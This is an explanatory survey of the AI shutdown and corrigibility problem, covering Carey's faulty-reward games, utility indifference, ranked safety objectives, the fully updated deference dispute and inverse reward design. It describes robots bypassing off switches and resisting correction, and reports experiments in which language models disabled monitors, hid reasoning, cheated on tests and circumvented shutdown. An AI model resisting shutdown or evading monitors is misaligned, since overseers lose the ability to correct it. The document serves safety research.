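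None of the three models, all from 2025, came close to this. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 on average and Lisa 9.5, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none. Yet when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead, all three gave lower ratings after Lisa's incomplete instructions, and the difference was clearest for GPT-5.1. The ten-order check includes the step these models missed, because low agreement automatically changes what the robot does.

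A robot may also have reason to disobey because it knows something about the world that the person doesn't. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model a guide dog whose handler can't see which commands are dangerous. The dog gains a point for refusing a harmful command and loses one for refusing a harmless one. If the handler can reach the goal safely, she gets there when both play their best strategies. But the dog would do better in a place from which she can never reach the goal, because it could keep collecting points for refusing harmful commands. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap. It arises because the dog earns points for the refusal itself, whereas a robot in the supervision game gains from disobeying only if the human also benefits.

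In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) simulate a robot that can obey, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. Training that penalised safety violations made the robot more likely to be too cautious. People who rated written examples trusted a robot most when it refused but offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley for a crate too heavy to lift.

*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) argues that people can no longer correct a language model that pushes back on bad instructions. The supervision game suggests a weaker conclusion. In that game, the robot learns even from orders it doesn't follow, so a person can usually get it to follow an order by repeating it, but only if the order is worth following under at least one of the robot's candidate hypotheses about the person's preferences.

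## Shutdown commands under a programming error in the reward

Milli and colleagues' simulated robots can lack a feature or misjudge how rational people are, but their code still calculates the reward from θ as its designer intended. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) introduces a bug into that calculation and adds an off switch. An uncertain robot's reason for letting a human stop it depends on its reward formula, so an error in the formula can remove that reason.

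### One wrong sign

In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe job worth 1 point and a risky job worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot's code contains the correct formula with probability 0.9 and has a plus sign in place of the minus with probability 0.1. The robot doesn't know that its code might be wrong.

| Value of θ | Safe job | Risky job, correct formula | Risky job, faulty formula |
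|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The human first orders one of the two jobs. The robot updates its belief about θ, assuming that people give the best order more than 99% of the time, and then does the job it expects to be worth more. A robot with the correct formula follows the order. If the human orders the safe job, for example, the robot infers that θ is almost certainly 1, in which case the risky job would lose 50 points.

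A robot with the faulty formula does the risky job whatever the human orders. This does no harm if θ is 0. But 5% of the time the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 points. That loss contributes −2.5 to the average, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. It is −1.05 at best, while a robot that obeyed would average 1.5. If the bug were less likely than about 6%, the average would be positive, but the human still could not prevent the loss.

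Learning θ doesn't help, because the faulty formula ranks the risky job first for both values. The robot can't learn θ from the orders anyway. It expects people to order the risky job whichever value is true, so it treats an order for the safe job as a mistake that is equally unlikely under both. If someone convinced the robot that θ is 1, it would have even more reason to do the risky job, because it would expect 54 points.

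The true reward is missing from the robot's candidates, but a little doubt about the sign would include it. Suppose the faulty robot gave the formula with a minus sign a probability of 1%, and expected one order in 200 to be a mistake. A single order for the safe job would raise its probability of losing 50 points on the risky job from 0.5% to 50%, so it would do the safe job. But the designer would have to anticipate this particular bug. Carey argues that a robot protected in this way would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which is far too much to compute. Designers would have to use approximations, which can also have bugs.

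### Adding an off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. In Carey's list of their conditions, the system should shut down when told to, have no incentive to prevent that order or to shut itself down, and create other agents only if they also obey shutdown orders.

In Carey's later games, the human can order a shutdown, worth 0 points, at one stage of the risky job, labeled "the button" in the table.

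| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does if θ is 1 | Human's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Finishes the risky job | At most −1.05 |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down when told | At least 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, but the robot can bypass the button | Bypasses it | At most −1.05 |
| The same, with 100 points for shutting down | Shuts itself down | 0 |
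| The same, with compensation for shutdown and 0.01 points deducted for bypassing | Shuts down when told | At least 0.9 |
| The same, with compensation for shutdown and 0.01 points added for bypassing | Bypasses the button | At most −1.05 |

A robot that decides for itself whether to shut down gains nothing from the off switch. The robot with the programming error expects at least 2 points from finishing the job and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the shutdown command.

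A robot with a hard-coded shutdown obeys a shutdown order regardless of what its formula implies. The human can order the safe job, then order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one anyway. A correct robot then earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The human can raise this average to 1.45 by ordering the risky job whenever θ is 0.

But the robot knows about the hard-coded shutdown and can plan around it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the same problem in a program that searches for ways to make paperclips. If someone adds a shutdown function, and the program correctly predicts that this will mean fewer paperclips, it will favour removing the function. Carey's faulty robot bypasses the button if doing so doesn't itself reduce its reward. It expects a mistaken shutdown order less than once in 400 times, which lowers its expected reward by at most 0.07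 points, but that is enough for it to choose the bypass.

The designer could reward the robot for shutting down. A reward of 100 points is more than either formula gives for anything else, so the faulty robot shuts itself down. But the correct robot does too, and the human gets nothing. A smaller reward doesn't solve the problem. If it is below 2 points, the faulty robot still finishes the risky job, and if it is above 2, the correct robot shuts down instead of doing anything useful.

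### Compensation for shutdown

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a scenario in which someone has a finger on a detonator and will destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI could take control of the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion. In Carey's version of this idea, a robot that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing.

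Carey first calculates the compensation at the button, where the robot then has no reason to resist shutdown, though it may still have a reason not to go there. If bypassing the button deducts 0.01 points, the faulty robot goes to the button and the human can stop it, but if bypassing adds 0.01 points, the robot never goes there and the human may lose 50 points. Carey considers such a gain as realistic as a loss, since a robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. Bypassing the button can also represent a robot removing its own ability to shut down, so the same 0.01-point difference determines whether it would build a successor without an off switch.

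The compensation could instead adjust to make the robot exactly indifferent between going to the button and avoiding it. But then the robot's choice is undefined. If the human broke the tie, the robot would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown. Carey objects that this would defeat the purpose of giving the robot autonomy, but leaves the problem unsolved.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a more recent solution. The agent can refuse a shutdown or any other change to its goal for free, so it has no reason to spend anything on preventing one. The designer then rewards every action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus, δ, if it accepts:

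reward = expected value of the action if the agent refuses + δ if it accepts.

The agent considers only this immediate reward. It therefore chooses the same actions as before, but accepts the shutdown to get the bonus.

Hudson's method works with any ordinary goal, including a mistaken one, so it would let a human stop Carey's faulty robot if bypassing the button had a cost. If bypassing the button instead added 0.01 points, the method would fail, because the robot would be indifferent to the shutdown itself but would bypass the button to collect the extra reward. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and stresses that disrupting the channel for updates should have at least a minimal cost.

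Hudson tested the method in two simulated grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross a tile that could request a shutdown, and it could disable the tile first. Agents using the method usually behaved as intended, while agents given a small or large reward for accepting shutdown, or hard-coded to accept it, almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit and received a new goal if a supervisor saw it pick unripe fruit. A large reward for updates worked about as well as Hudson's method, but agents with that reward often passed up ripe fruit to trigger an update. This resembles Carey's robot, which shuts itself down for 100 points.

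In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if they intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the new goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated 92% of the time, so the method mostly stopped them from resisting shutdown but did not make them do the task honestly.

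### How much of the code has to be right

If Carey's game lasted many rounds, Milli and colleagues' ten-order check would detect the sign error. No value of θ makes the safe job best under the faulty formula, so a robot repeatedly ordered to do that job would conclude that its model was wrong and keep obeying.

Carey describes a different bug that the check would miss. Suppose the robot's code treats two actions as one, and whenever the robot chooses that action, it does the worse of the two. For example, Maya's dishwasher has a quiet programme and a loud one, but the robot records both as "run the dishwasher". For ten evenings Maya orders the quiet programme, and the robot sends her orders directly to the machine. Its model predicts every order, so the robot passes the check, starts choosing for itself and runs the loud programme every night. If the better action were shutdown, the robot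 could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

A fair objection is that a bug can defeat almost any method, including a shutdown module, and that the theorem about deference in the off-switch game applies only to robots that calculate rewards correctly. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but argues that this part should be as small as possible. People need the off switch most when everything else has failed. If it works only when the prior, the reward formula and the robot's list of actions are all free of serious errors, it is likely to fail then.

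Carey therefore recommends a small, simple module that detects shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Ideally, programmers could rigorously verify its code. Even if the prior or the reward formula is wrong, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it.

The games support the first part of this proposal, because a hard-coded shutdown stops the faulty robot without anyone having to correct its formula. They also show that the second part is difficult, because the bug affects the incentives that determine whether the robot leaves the module alone. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe a system that meets both requirements, but doesn't construct one.

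### Ranking deference above the task

The ranked objectives in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, put deference first. In order of priority, the robot's five objectives are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The robot maximises a weighted sum:

total = α₁ × deference + α₂ × switch access + α₃ × truthfulness + α₄ × low impact + α₅ × task reward.

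Waiting for approval scores 1 for deference. Acting without it scores −1, and so does the robot shutting itself down. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, the condition that guarantees deference is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄ ÷ 2 + B × α₅.

A robot gains 2α₁ by waiting instead of acting, which is then more than it could lose on truthfulness, impact and the task combined. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game is to always wait.

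In Carey's game, B would be 54. If the impact penalty is always 0 or 1, weights of 230, 150, 115, 110 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions, and waiting scores at least 12 points more than acting, whichever sign the formula uses. The human can then refuse the risky job. A wrong prior over θ or a wrong model of the human wouldn't change this, because the proof that the robot waits doesn't depend on either.

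Other bugs could still defeat it. If the programmer typed 5,200 instead of 52, the robot might expect 5,202 points from the risky job and act without approval, unless separate code capped the task reward. If the deference objective had the wrong sign, the robot would avoid waiting. A robot that confused waiting with acting could fail in the same way as the one with the dishwasher.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates shutdown from the task.

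The paper uses two layers, and the second matters only when the first ranks the options equally. It argues that a single utility learned from people's choices would reflect whichever is more common, wanting the robot on or wanting it off, and so couldn't fully represent both.

With ranked objectives, only the deference objective, the switch objective and the limit on the task reward have to be right. If these parts stay simple, they are close to Carey's small module. For language models, however, Nayebi suggests estimating them, for example by using the probability of a stop token to measure deference. Nayebi proves that small errors in the objectives or in planning cause only a small chance of failure. The paper's abstract describes these errors as averages, but the theorem requires the combined objective to be nearly right in every possible situation. A system could have a low average error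 and still be badly wrong in the rare situations where someone needs to shut it down.

The guarantee for games with many rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ ÷ (1 − γ), where a safety margin is the least the robot gains by correcting one kind of violation, γ is the discount factor, and M is the largest possible total in one round. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward three steps away would then count less than 1/700 as much as an immediate one. Nayebi notes that for deference alone, larger weights are enough only when γ is below 1/2, and suggests capping rewards otherwise. Capping the task reward wouldn't remove either limit, because both remain even if the task reward is always zero.

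A robot that always waits for approval also gives up the autonomy that Carey wanted to keep, and it is only as safe as the person who approves its actions. To show that the robot will benefit people on average, Nayebi assumes that shutting down is not harmful on average and that the human always refuses approval when the evidence favours shutdown. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action loses 2 points, shutting down loses 1, and the human approves everything, so the robot loses 2 points every time even though it defers perfectly.

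## The fully updated deference argument and the dispute over it

A robot in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something it doesn't. If the robot can learn what she knows, that reason disappears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* that a capable enough robot would foresee this and resist shutdown from the start. A robot is fully updated when it has learned everything it can from the available evidence.

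### Learning first, then acting

The robot in Arbital's argument considers three candidate rewards and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The robot also believes that people know which candidate is right and would therefore achieve something fairly good under that reward if the robot shut down.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander describes a robot that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The robot concludes that blue paperclips are wrong and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the other two options. It could ignore the evidence and keep making blue paperclips, switch to red paperclips, switch to yellow staples, make half red paperclips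 and half yellow staples, or shut down and let people decide.

Suppose, for illustration, that making the right product is worth 1 point and making the wrong one is worth −0.2 because it wastes materials. Choosing either product is then worth 0.4 on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2), and so is making half of each. If people would get 0.6 without the robot under either candidate reward, the robot should shut down.

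In general, let U₂ and U₃ be the two remaining candidates and c the robot's best compromise between them. Let v₂ and v₃ be what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were true. The robot prefers to shut down if

0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃) > 0.5 × U₂(c) + 0.5 × U₃(c).

People can be much worse than the robot at pursuing a known goal and still score higher in this comparison, because they pursue the right one. Their advantage grows with the number of candidates. With ten equally likely products and the same scores, the robot's guess would be worth −0.08. But what people do must score reasonably well under the robot's own candidates. Arbital points out that if paperclips and staples were the only possibilities, a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples would probably score higher than anything people would plausibly do.

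So far the robot defers. But it can also avoid shutdown, find out which candidate is right, and then act on it. If the delay loses 0.05 points, this option is worth 0.95 under either remaining candidate. The table compares what the robot expects with what people would actually get. In the last column, people want neither product, and a robot that devoted the world's resources to either one would cause a disaster worth −100.

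| Option | What the robot expects | If people want red paperclips or yellow staples | If people want something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.4 | 0.4 on average | −100 |
| Shut down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Learn, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | −100 |

Staying on is the right choice if the truth is among the robot's candidates, and people gain 0.35 points from it, but it is disastrous if the truth is missing. A designer who thought the chance of that was more than about 1 in 290 would want the robot to shut down. The robot gives that possibility zero probability, so it leaves it out of its calculation.

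Alexander also imagines a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it can't yet be sure which colour they like. It asks them, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The robot was uncertain only about the colour, so that was all it wanted to learn.

### Resisting before the learning is done

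The robot would not defer even while it was still uncertain. When it gives each remaining candidate a probability of 0.5, it already knows that it will settle on one of them and that staying on is worth 0.95 in either case. It would therefore give up as much as 0.35 points now to keep its off switch out of reach. Arbital argues more generally that if people can predict that a robot will eventually want to act without interference, a sufficiently capable robot can predict it too, and will behave as though it had already finished learning.

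The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Shutting down would again be the better option if finding the right candidate took so long that the delay lost more than 0.4 points, but very capable robots would probably learn quickly.

Repeating the order wouldn't help much either. The first attempt to shut the robot down was evidence against blue paperclips, and under both remaining candidates a rational, well-informed person would let the robot continue. The robot would therefore treat a second attempt as a mistake that is equally likely under either candidate, just as Carey's faulty robot treated an order for the safe job.

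### Uncertainty that never goes away

If learning ends deference, designers might try to build a robot that believes it can never learn which candidate is right. Arbital considers several versions of this idea and finds that each removes the robot's reason to defer.

The robot defers only if it expects people to do well under the true candidate objective. It must therefore believe that their behaviour depends on which candidate is true, so it can learn which one is true by watching them. If designers instead have it believe that people do much the same thing under every candidate, that behaviour must be fairly good under all of them for the robot to defer. But the robot can then probably find a course of action that is even better under every candidate, so it gains nothing by leaving the job to people.

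The last possibility is that people's behaviour has nothing to do with the true candidate. With the invented numbers, people would pursue the right product only half the time. If they score 0.6 when they are right and −0.2 when they are wrong, shutdown is worth 0.2 on average, and the robot does better by acting immediately. Since it can't learn anything more, it multiplies each candidate's reward by that candidate's probability and maximises the total. That total is a fixed reward, which the robot will defend as it would any other.

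The programmers might notice the mistake and try to replace the prior. The robot would have a reason to resist this too, because it expects a different prior to lead to actions that score worse under its current prior.

### Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's answers

Alexander published a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and helped to develop assistance games. Russell's main objection is that the robot in the example has a bad prior. It could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colours. A robot with a sound prior starts with weak beliefs and converges gradually. In the meantime it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing.

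Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops exploring well before it is certain, either because it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining doubts or because the evidence isn't worth collecting. Suppose the paperclip robot gives some probability to "neither product", but nothing it can observe will change that probability. If it is 1%, learning the colour and then acting is worth about −0.06 on average, so the robot shuts down. If it is 0.1%, the same plan is worth about 0.85, so the robot goes ahead. Besides a prior that avoids zeros, the robot therefore needs evidence that can raise the probability of the true reward, which requires a good enough model of how people behave.

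Russell also appeals to the off-switch game, where the action in question is doing nothing and continuing to observe. He argues that the robot should ask before doing even that, unless it already knows what the human will decide. He sees nothing wrong with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but the robot has a reason to ask if there is any doubt, for example because it is using scarce resources or standing on a railway line.

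Yudkowsky doesn't answer this separately in the published exchange, but the point about foresight applies. The robot judges its whole plan to observe and then act, and every one of its candidates rates that plan above shutdown. It would therefore expect a rational person to say yes, and would attribute a refusal to error. Russell's reply works for a robot that thinks continuing might do harm, and whether it thinks so depends on its prior.

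Another reply is that the learned reward need not be perfect. Russell imagines a prior that excludes the true reward but includes one that is 0.1% different, in the sense that a robot maximising it would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could manage by themselves. Yudkowsky worries that any learning rule anyone can currently state will produce a reward far from human values, so maximising that reward would destroy everything people care about.

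Russell's conclusion follows from his definition, which measures the difference between two rewards by its consequences. Rewards can also be close in a way that gives no such protection. Suppose a robot values 999 of 1,000 possible outcomes correctly but mistakes a terrible one for the best. Although its reward is wrong about only 0.1% of the outcomes, the robot will bring about the terrible one.

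Alexander had also complained that learning what people want only moves the problem to the learning rule, which someone must still get right. Russell replies that this is how computer science makes progress. Writing down a method for finding square roots and proving it correct is a real advance over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them. But if the rule contains a mistake, a robot that follows it still won't let anyone correct the mistake. The comparison with square roots is also weak because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but there is no equally simple way to check a learned reward.

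Alexander doesn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He concludes that they disagree about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky is right if this is possible, and otherwise Russell is.

### When deference ends, and whether that is bad

The argument combines two claims. One is that a robot that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring when it has nothing left to learn. The other is that people will be worse off when it stops.

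The claim that deference ends is hard to dispute. A participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is information left to gain, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. These views are consistent, because the end of deference does no harm if the robot has learned the right thing.

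Some alignment researchers argue that the problem therefore reduces to more familiar ones. If the true reward is among the candidates and the robot's beliefs are accurate, the robot is right that shutdown would leave people worse off, and wanting it to defer anyway means preferring 0.6 to 0.95. If the robot is wrong, its prior may have excluded the truth, or its code may have a bug, which is a danger for almost any approach. Competition may also push developers to select systems that get things done over systems with accurate beliefs. On this view, deference is a distraction, and researchers should work on priors and on keeping beliefs accurate.

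That analysis seems right about the causes, but it leaves uncertainty much less useful than people had hoped. Designers want a corrigible robot because they doubt that they can specify a learning procedure that ends at the right reward. If the robot accepts correction indefinitely only when that procedure is right, they still have to specify it correctly. However, a robot that is years away from being fully updated may defer in the meantime, and its designers could use those years to improve its prior.

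People can't easily tell whether a robot has stopped deferring for a good reason. In the kitchen example, the robot became less obedient both when it had learned what Maya wanted and when it lacked a feature for her grandmother's china. A working off switch would be most useful when people couldn't tell these cases apart.

Another defence of the assistance game is that nobody should expect a rational robot to keep letting people change its mind forever, but it should respond to strong evidence that it has missed something. If frightened people insist on shutting down a robot that had put the chance of this at one in a billion, the robot should suspect that the true explanation isn't among its hypotheses and look for new ones.

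This is sensible advice, but Bayes' rule can't add a candidate to the list. The robot's model of human error also affects how improbable it finds repeated shutdown orders. If it expects one shutdown order in 200 to be a mistake, it would take four independent mistakes for the probability to fall to about one in a billion. But if it thinks people have misunderstood its plans, a single misunderstanding explains all four orders.

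### A prior that ends in the right place

According to Arbital, if someone could write a prior that came close to what people really want once the robot had seen all the evidence, the programmers could let the robot learn and improve as fast as it could and would hardly need to correct it. People need the off switch when the prior leads the robot to a different goal, and then the robot has a reason to resist. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can write a prior whose fully updated result is acceptable.

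Even a prior that gives some probability to every reward a computer program can calculate would not let a robot distinguish the Maya who wants quiet from Armstrong and Mindermann's alternative, a Maya who wants noise and always fails to get it. No real machine could do the calculations this prior requires, but with unlimited computing power, the fully updated robot would still believe whatever its prior implied about the two.

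*The Specification Trap* raises a doubt about utility functions that also applies to this prior. The paper follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If that is right, no list of utility functions, however long, contains the true one.

Russell's position, however, requires only that people can live with the errors left after learning. Many different rewards might serve people well, and their wish not to be killed by a robot is among the easiest things to learn. The requirement is more plausible for a robot that does the dishes than for one that could reshape the world, where a remaining error could do more damage. Arbital reported in 2017 that nobody had yet formally proposed such a prior that withstood initial criticism. The studies of reward inference discussed earlier don't settle the matter either, because their robots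 usually had to learn only a few numbers.

### Replies from 2026

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the idea that a request to shut down will change what a robot wants to do. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to, because its preference is different once someone has asked. Similarly, a robot that would rather keep running may want to stop after a request, because the request is a credible sign that continuing could end in catastrophe. The request is stronger evidence if people can also say how worried they are.

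With the invented numbers, if continuing could lead to a loss of 100 points, shutdown becomes the better choice once a request raises the robot's probability of that loss to only about one in 290. But the robot must have at least one candidate under which the outcome is a loss. It must also doubt that it could avoid the danger by staying on and learning more, which is the option that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

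Thorstad also argues that a robot that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it. This doesn't depend on uncertainty. Suppose evading a request loses 0.4 points under every candidate. Learning and then acting is now worth 0.55, so the robot shuts down, which is worth 0.6. It would do the same after learning everything it could. However, designers would have to build this penalty into the candidates and make it large enough, since the robot would still resist with a penalty of 0.3.

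Thorstad argues that anyone who expects catastrophic resistance to shutdown must defend the strong assumption that the system will be badly confused about human wishes, or not care about them, even when people state them emphatically. Failing to do exactly what people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after a clear warning. This is a fair demand to make of a prediction, because Yudkowsky's argument shows what would follow from a bad enough prior but not how likely such a prior is.

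Experiments with language models provide limited evidence on this dispute. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results fit Thorstad's distinction between general preferences and preferences after a request, but they don't test Yudkowsky's argument, because no model had to choose between shutting down and learning more about what people wanted.

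*The Veto Variable* conjectures that most real systems will behave as though their goals are already settled, so deference that comes from reward uncertainty would rarely appear. The paper acknowledges rival views, including one it attributes to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback. On that view, training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. A robot trained this way would accept correction out of habit or preference, and learning more about θ would not necessarily change that.

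### Deference that outlasts uncertainty

Arbital suggests looking for a robot that believes its own reasoning will reach the wrong answer, even after taking this belief into account. The closest model is Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city the man picks, he then has a reason to wish he had picked the other. A robot that thought about its own conclusions this way might see shutting down as the only safe choice. But decision theories disagree about the puzzle, and Arbital doesn't claim that any of them gives reasoning a designer could use.

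A more developed proposal uses incomplete preferences. Someone's preferences are incomplete if there are two options that they neither rank nor consider equally good. Researchers have applied the idea to both the human's preferences and the robot's, with very different results for deference.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from December 2025, considers a human with incomplete preferences. Suppose Maya cares about both cleanliness and quiet, but has no fixed way to trade one against the other. Running the dishwasher gives her 2 points of cleanliness and none of quiet, while leaving the dishes gives her 2 points of quiet and none of cleanliness. If the robot makes her choose, she has to weigh the two somehow. If her weight on cleanliness averages 0.55 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses the dishwasher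 about 69% of the time. The other 31% of her choices look inconsistent to the robot, although she has made no mistake. A robot certain of her average preference would treat those choices as errors and stop deferring.

The paper's remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the robot learn several utilities instead of one. The paper proves that if the human is rational, deferring is then never worse than the robot's alternatives, even if the robot has no uncertainty. This removes one false reason to overrule people, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument. As in the off-switch game, a robot that is certain still gains nothing by deferring, so a small penalty for asking or a few real mistakes by the human would make deferring the worse choice.

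*The Specification Trap* makes a related objection. A robot can represent conflicting values without ranking them, but it must still choose one action. For Maya's dishes, it could weigh cleanliness against quiet, which brings back a single reward, or choose arbitrarily. It could also ask her every time, which would preserve deference but rarely be practical.

A more direct answer is to give the robot itself incomplete preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this is costly. The problem arises when the agent prefers what follows if the button is pressed to what follows if it isn't, or the reverse. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Since shutdown changes the length,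 such an agent would have no preference between shutting down now for 0.6 points and staying on for 0.95. As *The Veto Variable* notes, this requires no uncertainty about the goal, so neither a full update nor a bad prior would undermine it.

Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) to train agents of this kind. Their agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where they can press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers measure two properties:

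neutrality = −(the sum of P(length) × log₂ P(length) over every possible length);

usefulness = the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given how long the game lasts.

Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it does as well as possible in each length of game. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. The number of coins it misses can grow without limit, but because it chooses evenly between two lengths, it always collects on average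 at least half of what it could have. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

The loss might be acceptable in a robot whose prior nobody trusts. But neutrality is weaker than obedience. It removes a motive for giving up coins to stay on, yet half the time this agent still presses the button that delays shutdown.

Designers who want obedience can instead reward the robot directly for following shutdown orders, whatever it believes about θ. The December 2025 paper explains why a fixed bonus is not enough. If staying on gains 0.35 points per task, a 10-point bonus for obeying is too small once the robot has 29 tasks ahead of it. The paper therefore ranks the shutdown order above any number of tasks. It argues that shutdown orders are easier to rank this way than moral rules such as "do not kill", because a shutdown order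 is fairly clear and engineers already know how to bring many machines to a safe stop.

Hudson points out that the off-switch theorem applies only to a robot that is already trying to maximise the human's reward, and nobody has a reliable way to build one. Ranking goals, or transforming them by Hudson's method, avoids that requirement but leaves the wrong goal in place until someone intervenes, so the paperclip robot would keep making paperclips until someone told it to stop.

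## Planning that does not trust the prior: inverse reward design and regret guarantees

Designers who can't write a prior they trust can still change what the robot does with it. Tempering, discussed earlier, slows the growth of the robot's confidence but doesn't change how it plans. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does change the planning. Its robot treats the reward its designer wrote down only as evidence of what the designer wants, and plans cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

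In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. If it takes her reward literally, it will drive straight through it. But if the robot knows which maps she had in mind, it can infer that the missing penalty for lava is no evidence that lava is harmless, because a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same routes on those maps.

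### From a written reward to a belief

The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training map. If w is a candidate for the true weights and v is the set of weights she wrote, then

P(v | w) = exp(β × w·φ(v)) ÷ Z(w).

Here φ(v) lists the features of the route the robot takes on the training map when it maximises v, and w·φ(v) is the true value of that route if w is right. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ(u)) over every reward u that Alice could have written. The coefficient β now measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

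P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(v)) ÷ Z(w).

Suppose the training map has one dirt route and one grass route, and Alice can write a reward that favours either. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 1 point more to her. If she cares only about speed, the grass route is worth 1 point more. With a β of 2, she writes the reward that favours dirt with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Seeing that reward therefore raises the odds that she dislikes grass by a factor of 7.4.

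No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot's belief about it does not change.

So the posterior over lava's reward is wide only if the prior was wide. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the method still needs a prior over true rewards and a way to approximate the posterior. The approximation is hard because each term in Z(w) requires planning a route for another reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of rewards, or treat the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of the route it produces and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to them.

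### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A broad belief about the reward doesn't by itself make a robot careful. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, the average weight on it is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward would drive through it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample candidate rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case value across those samples. One version evaluates the whole route using the single candidate that gives it the lowest value. The other uses the worst candidate at each step separately. The second version avoided lava much more reliably in their tests, probably because no single sample then has to assign the right reward to every kind of terrain.

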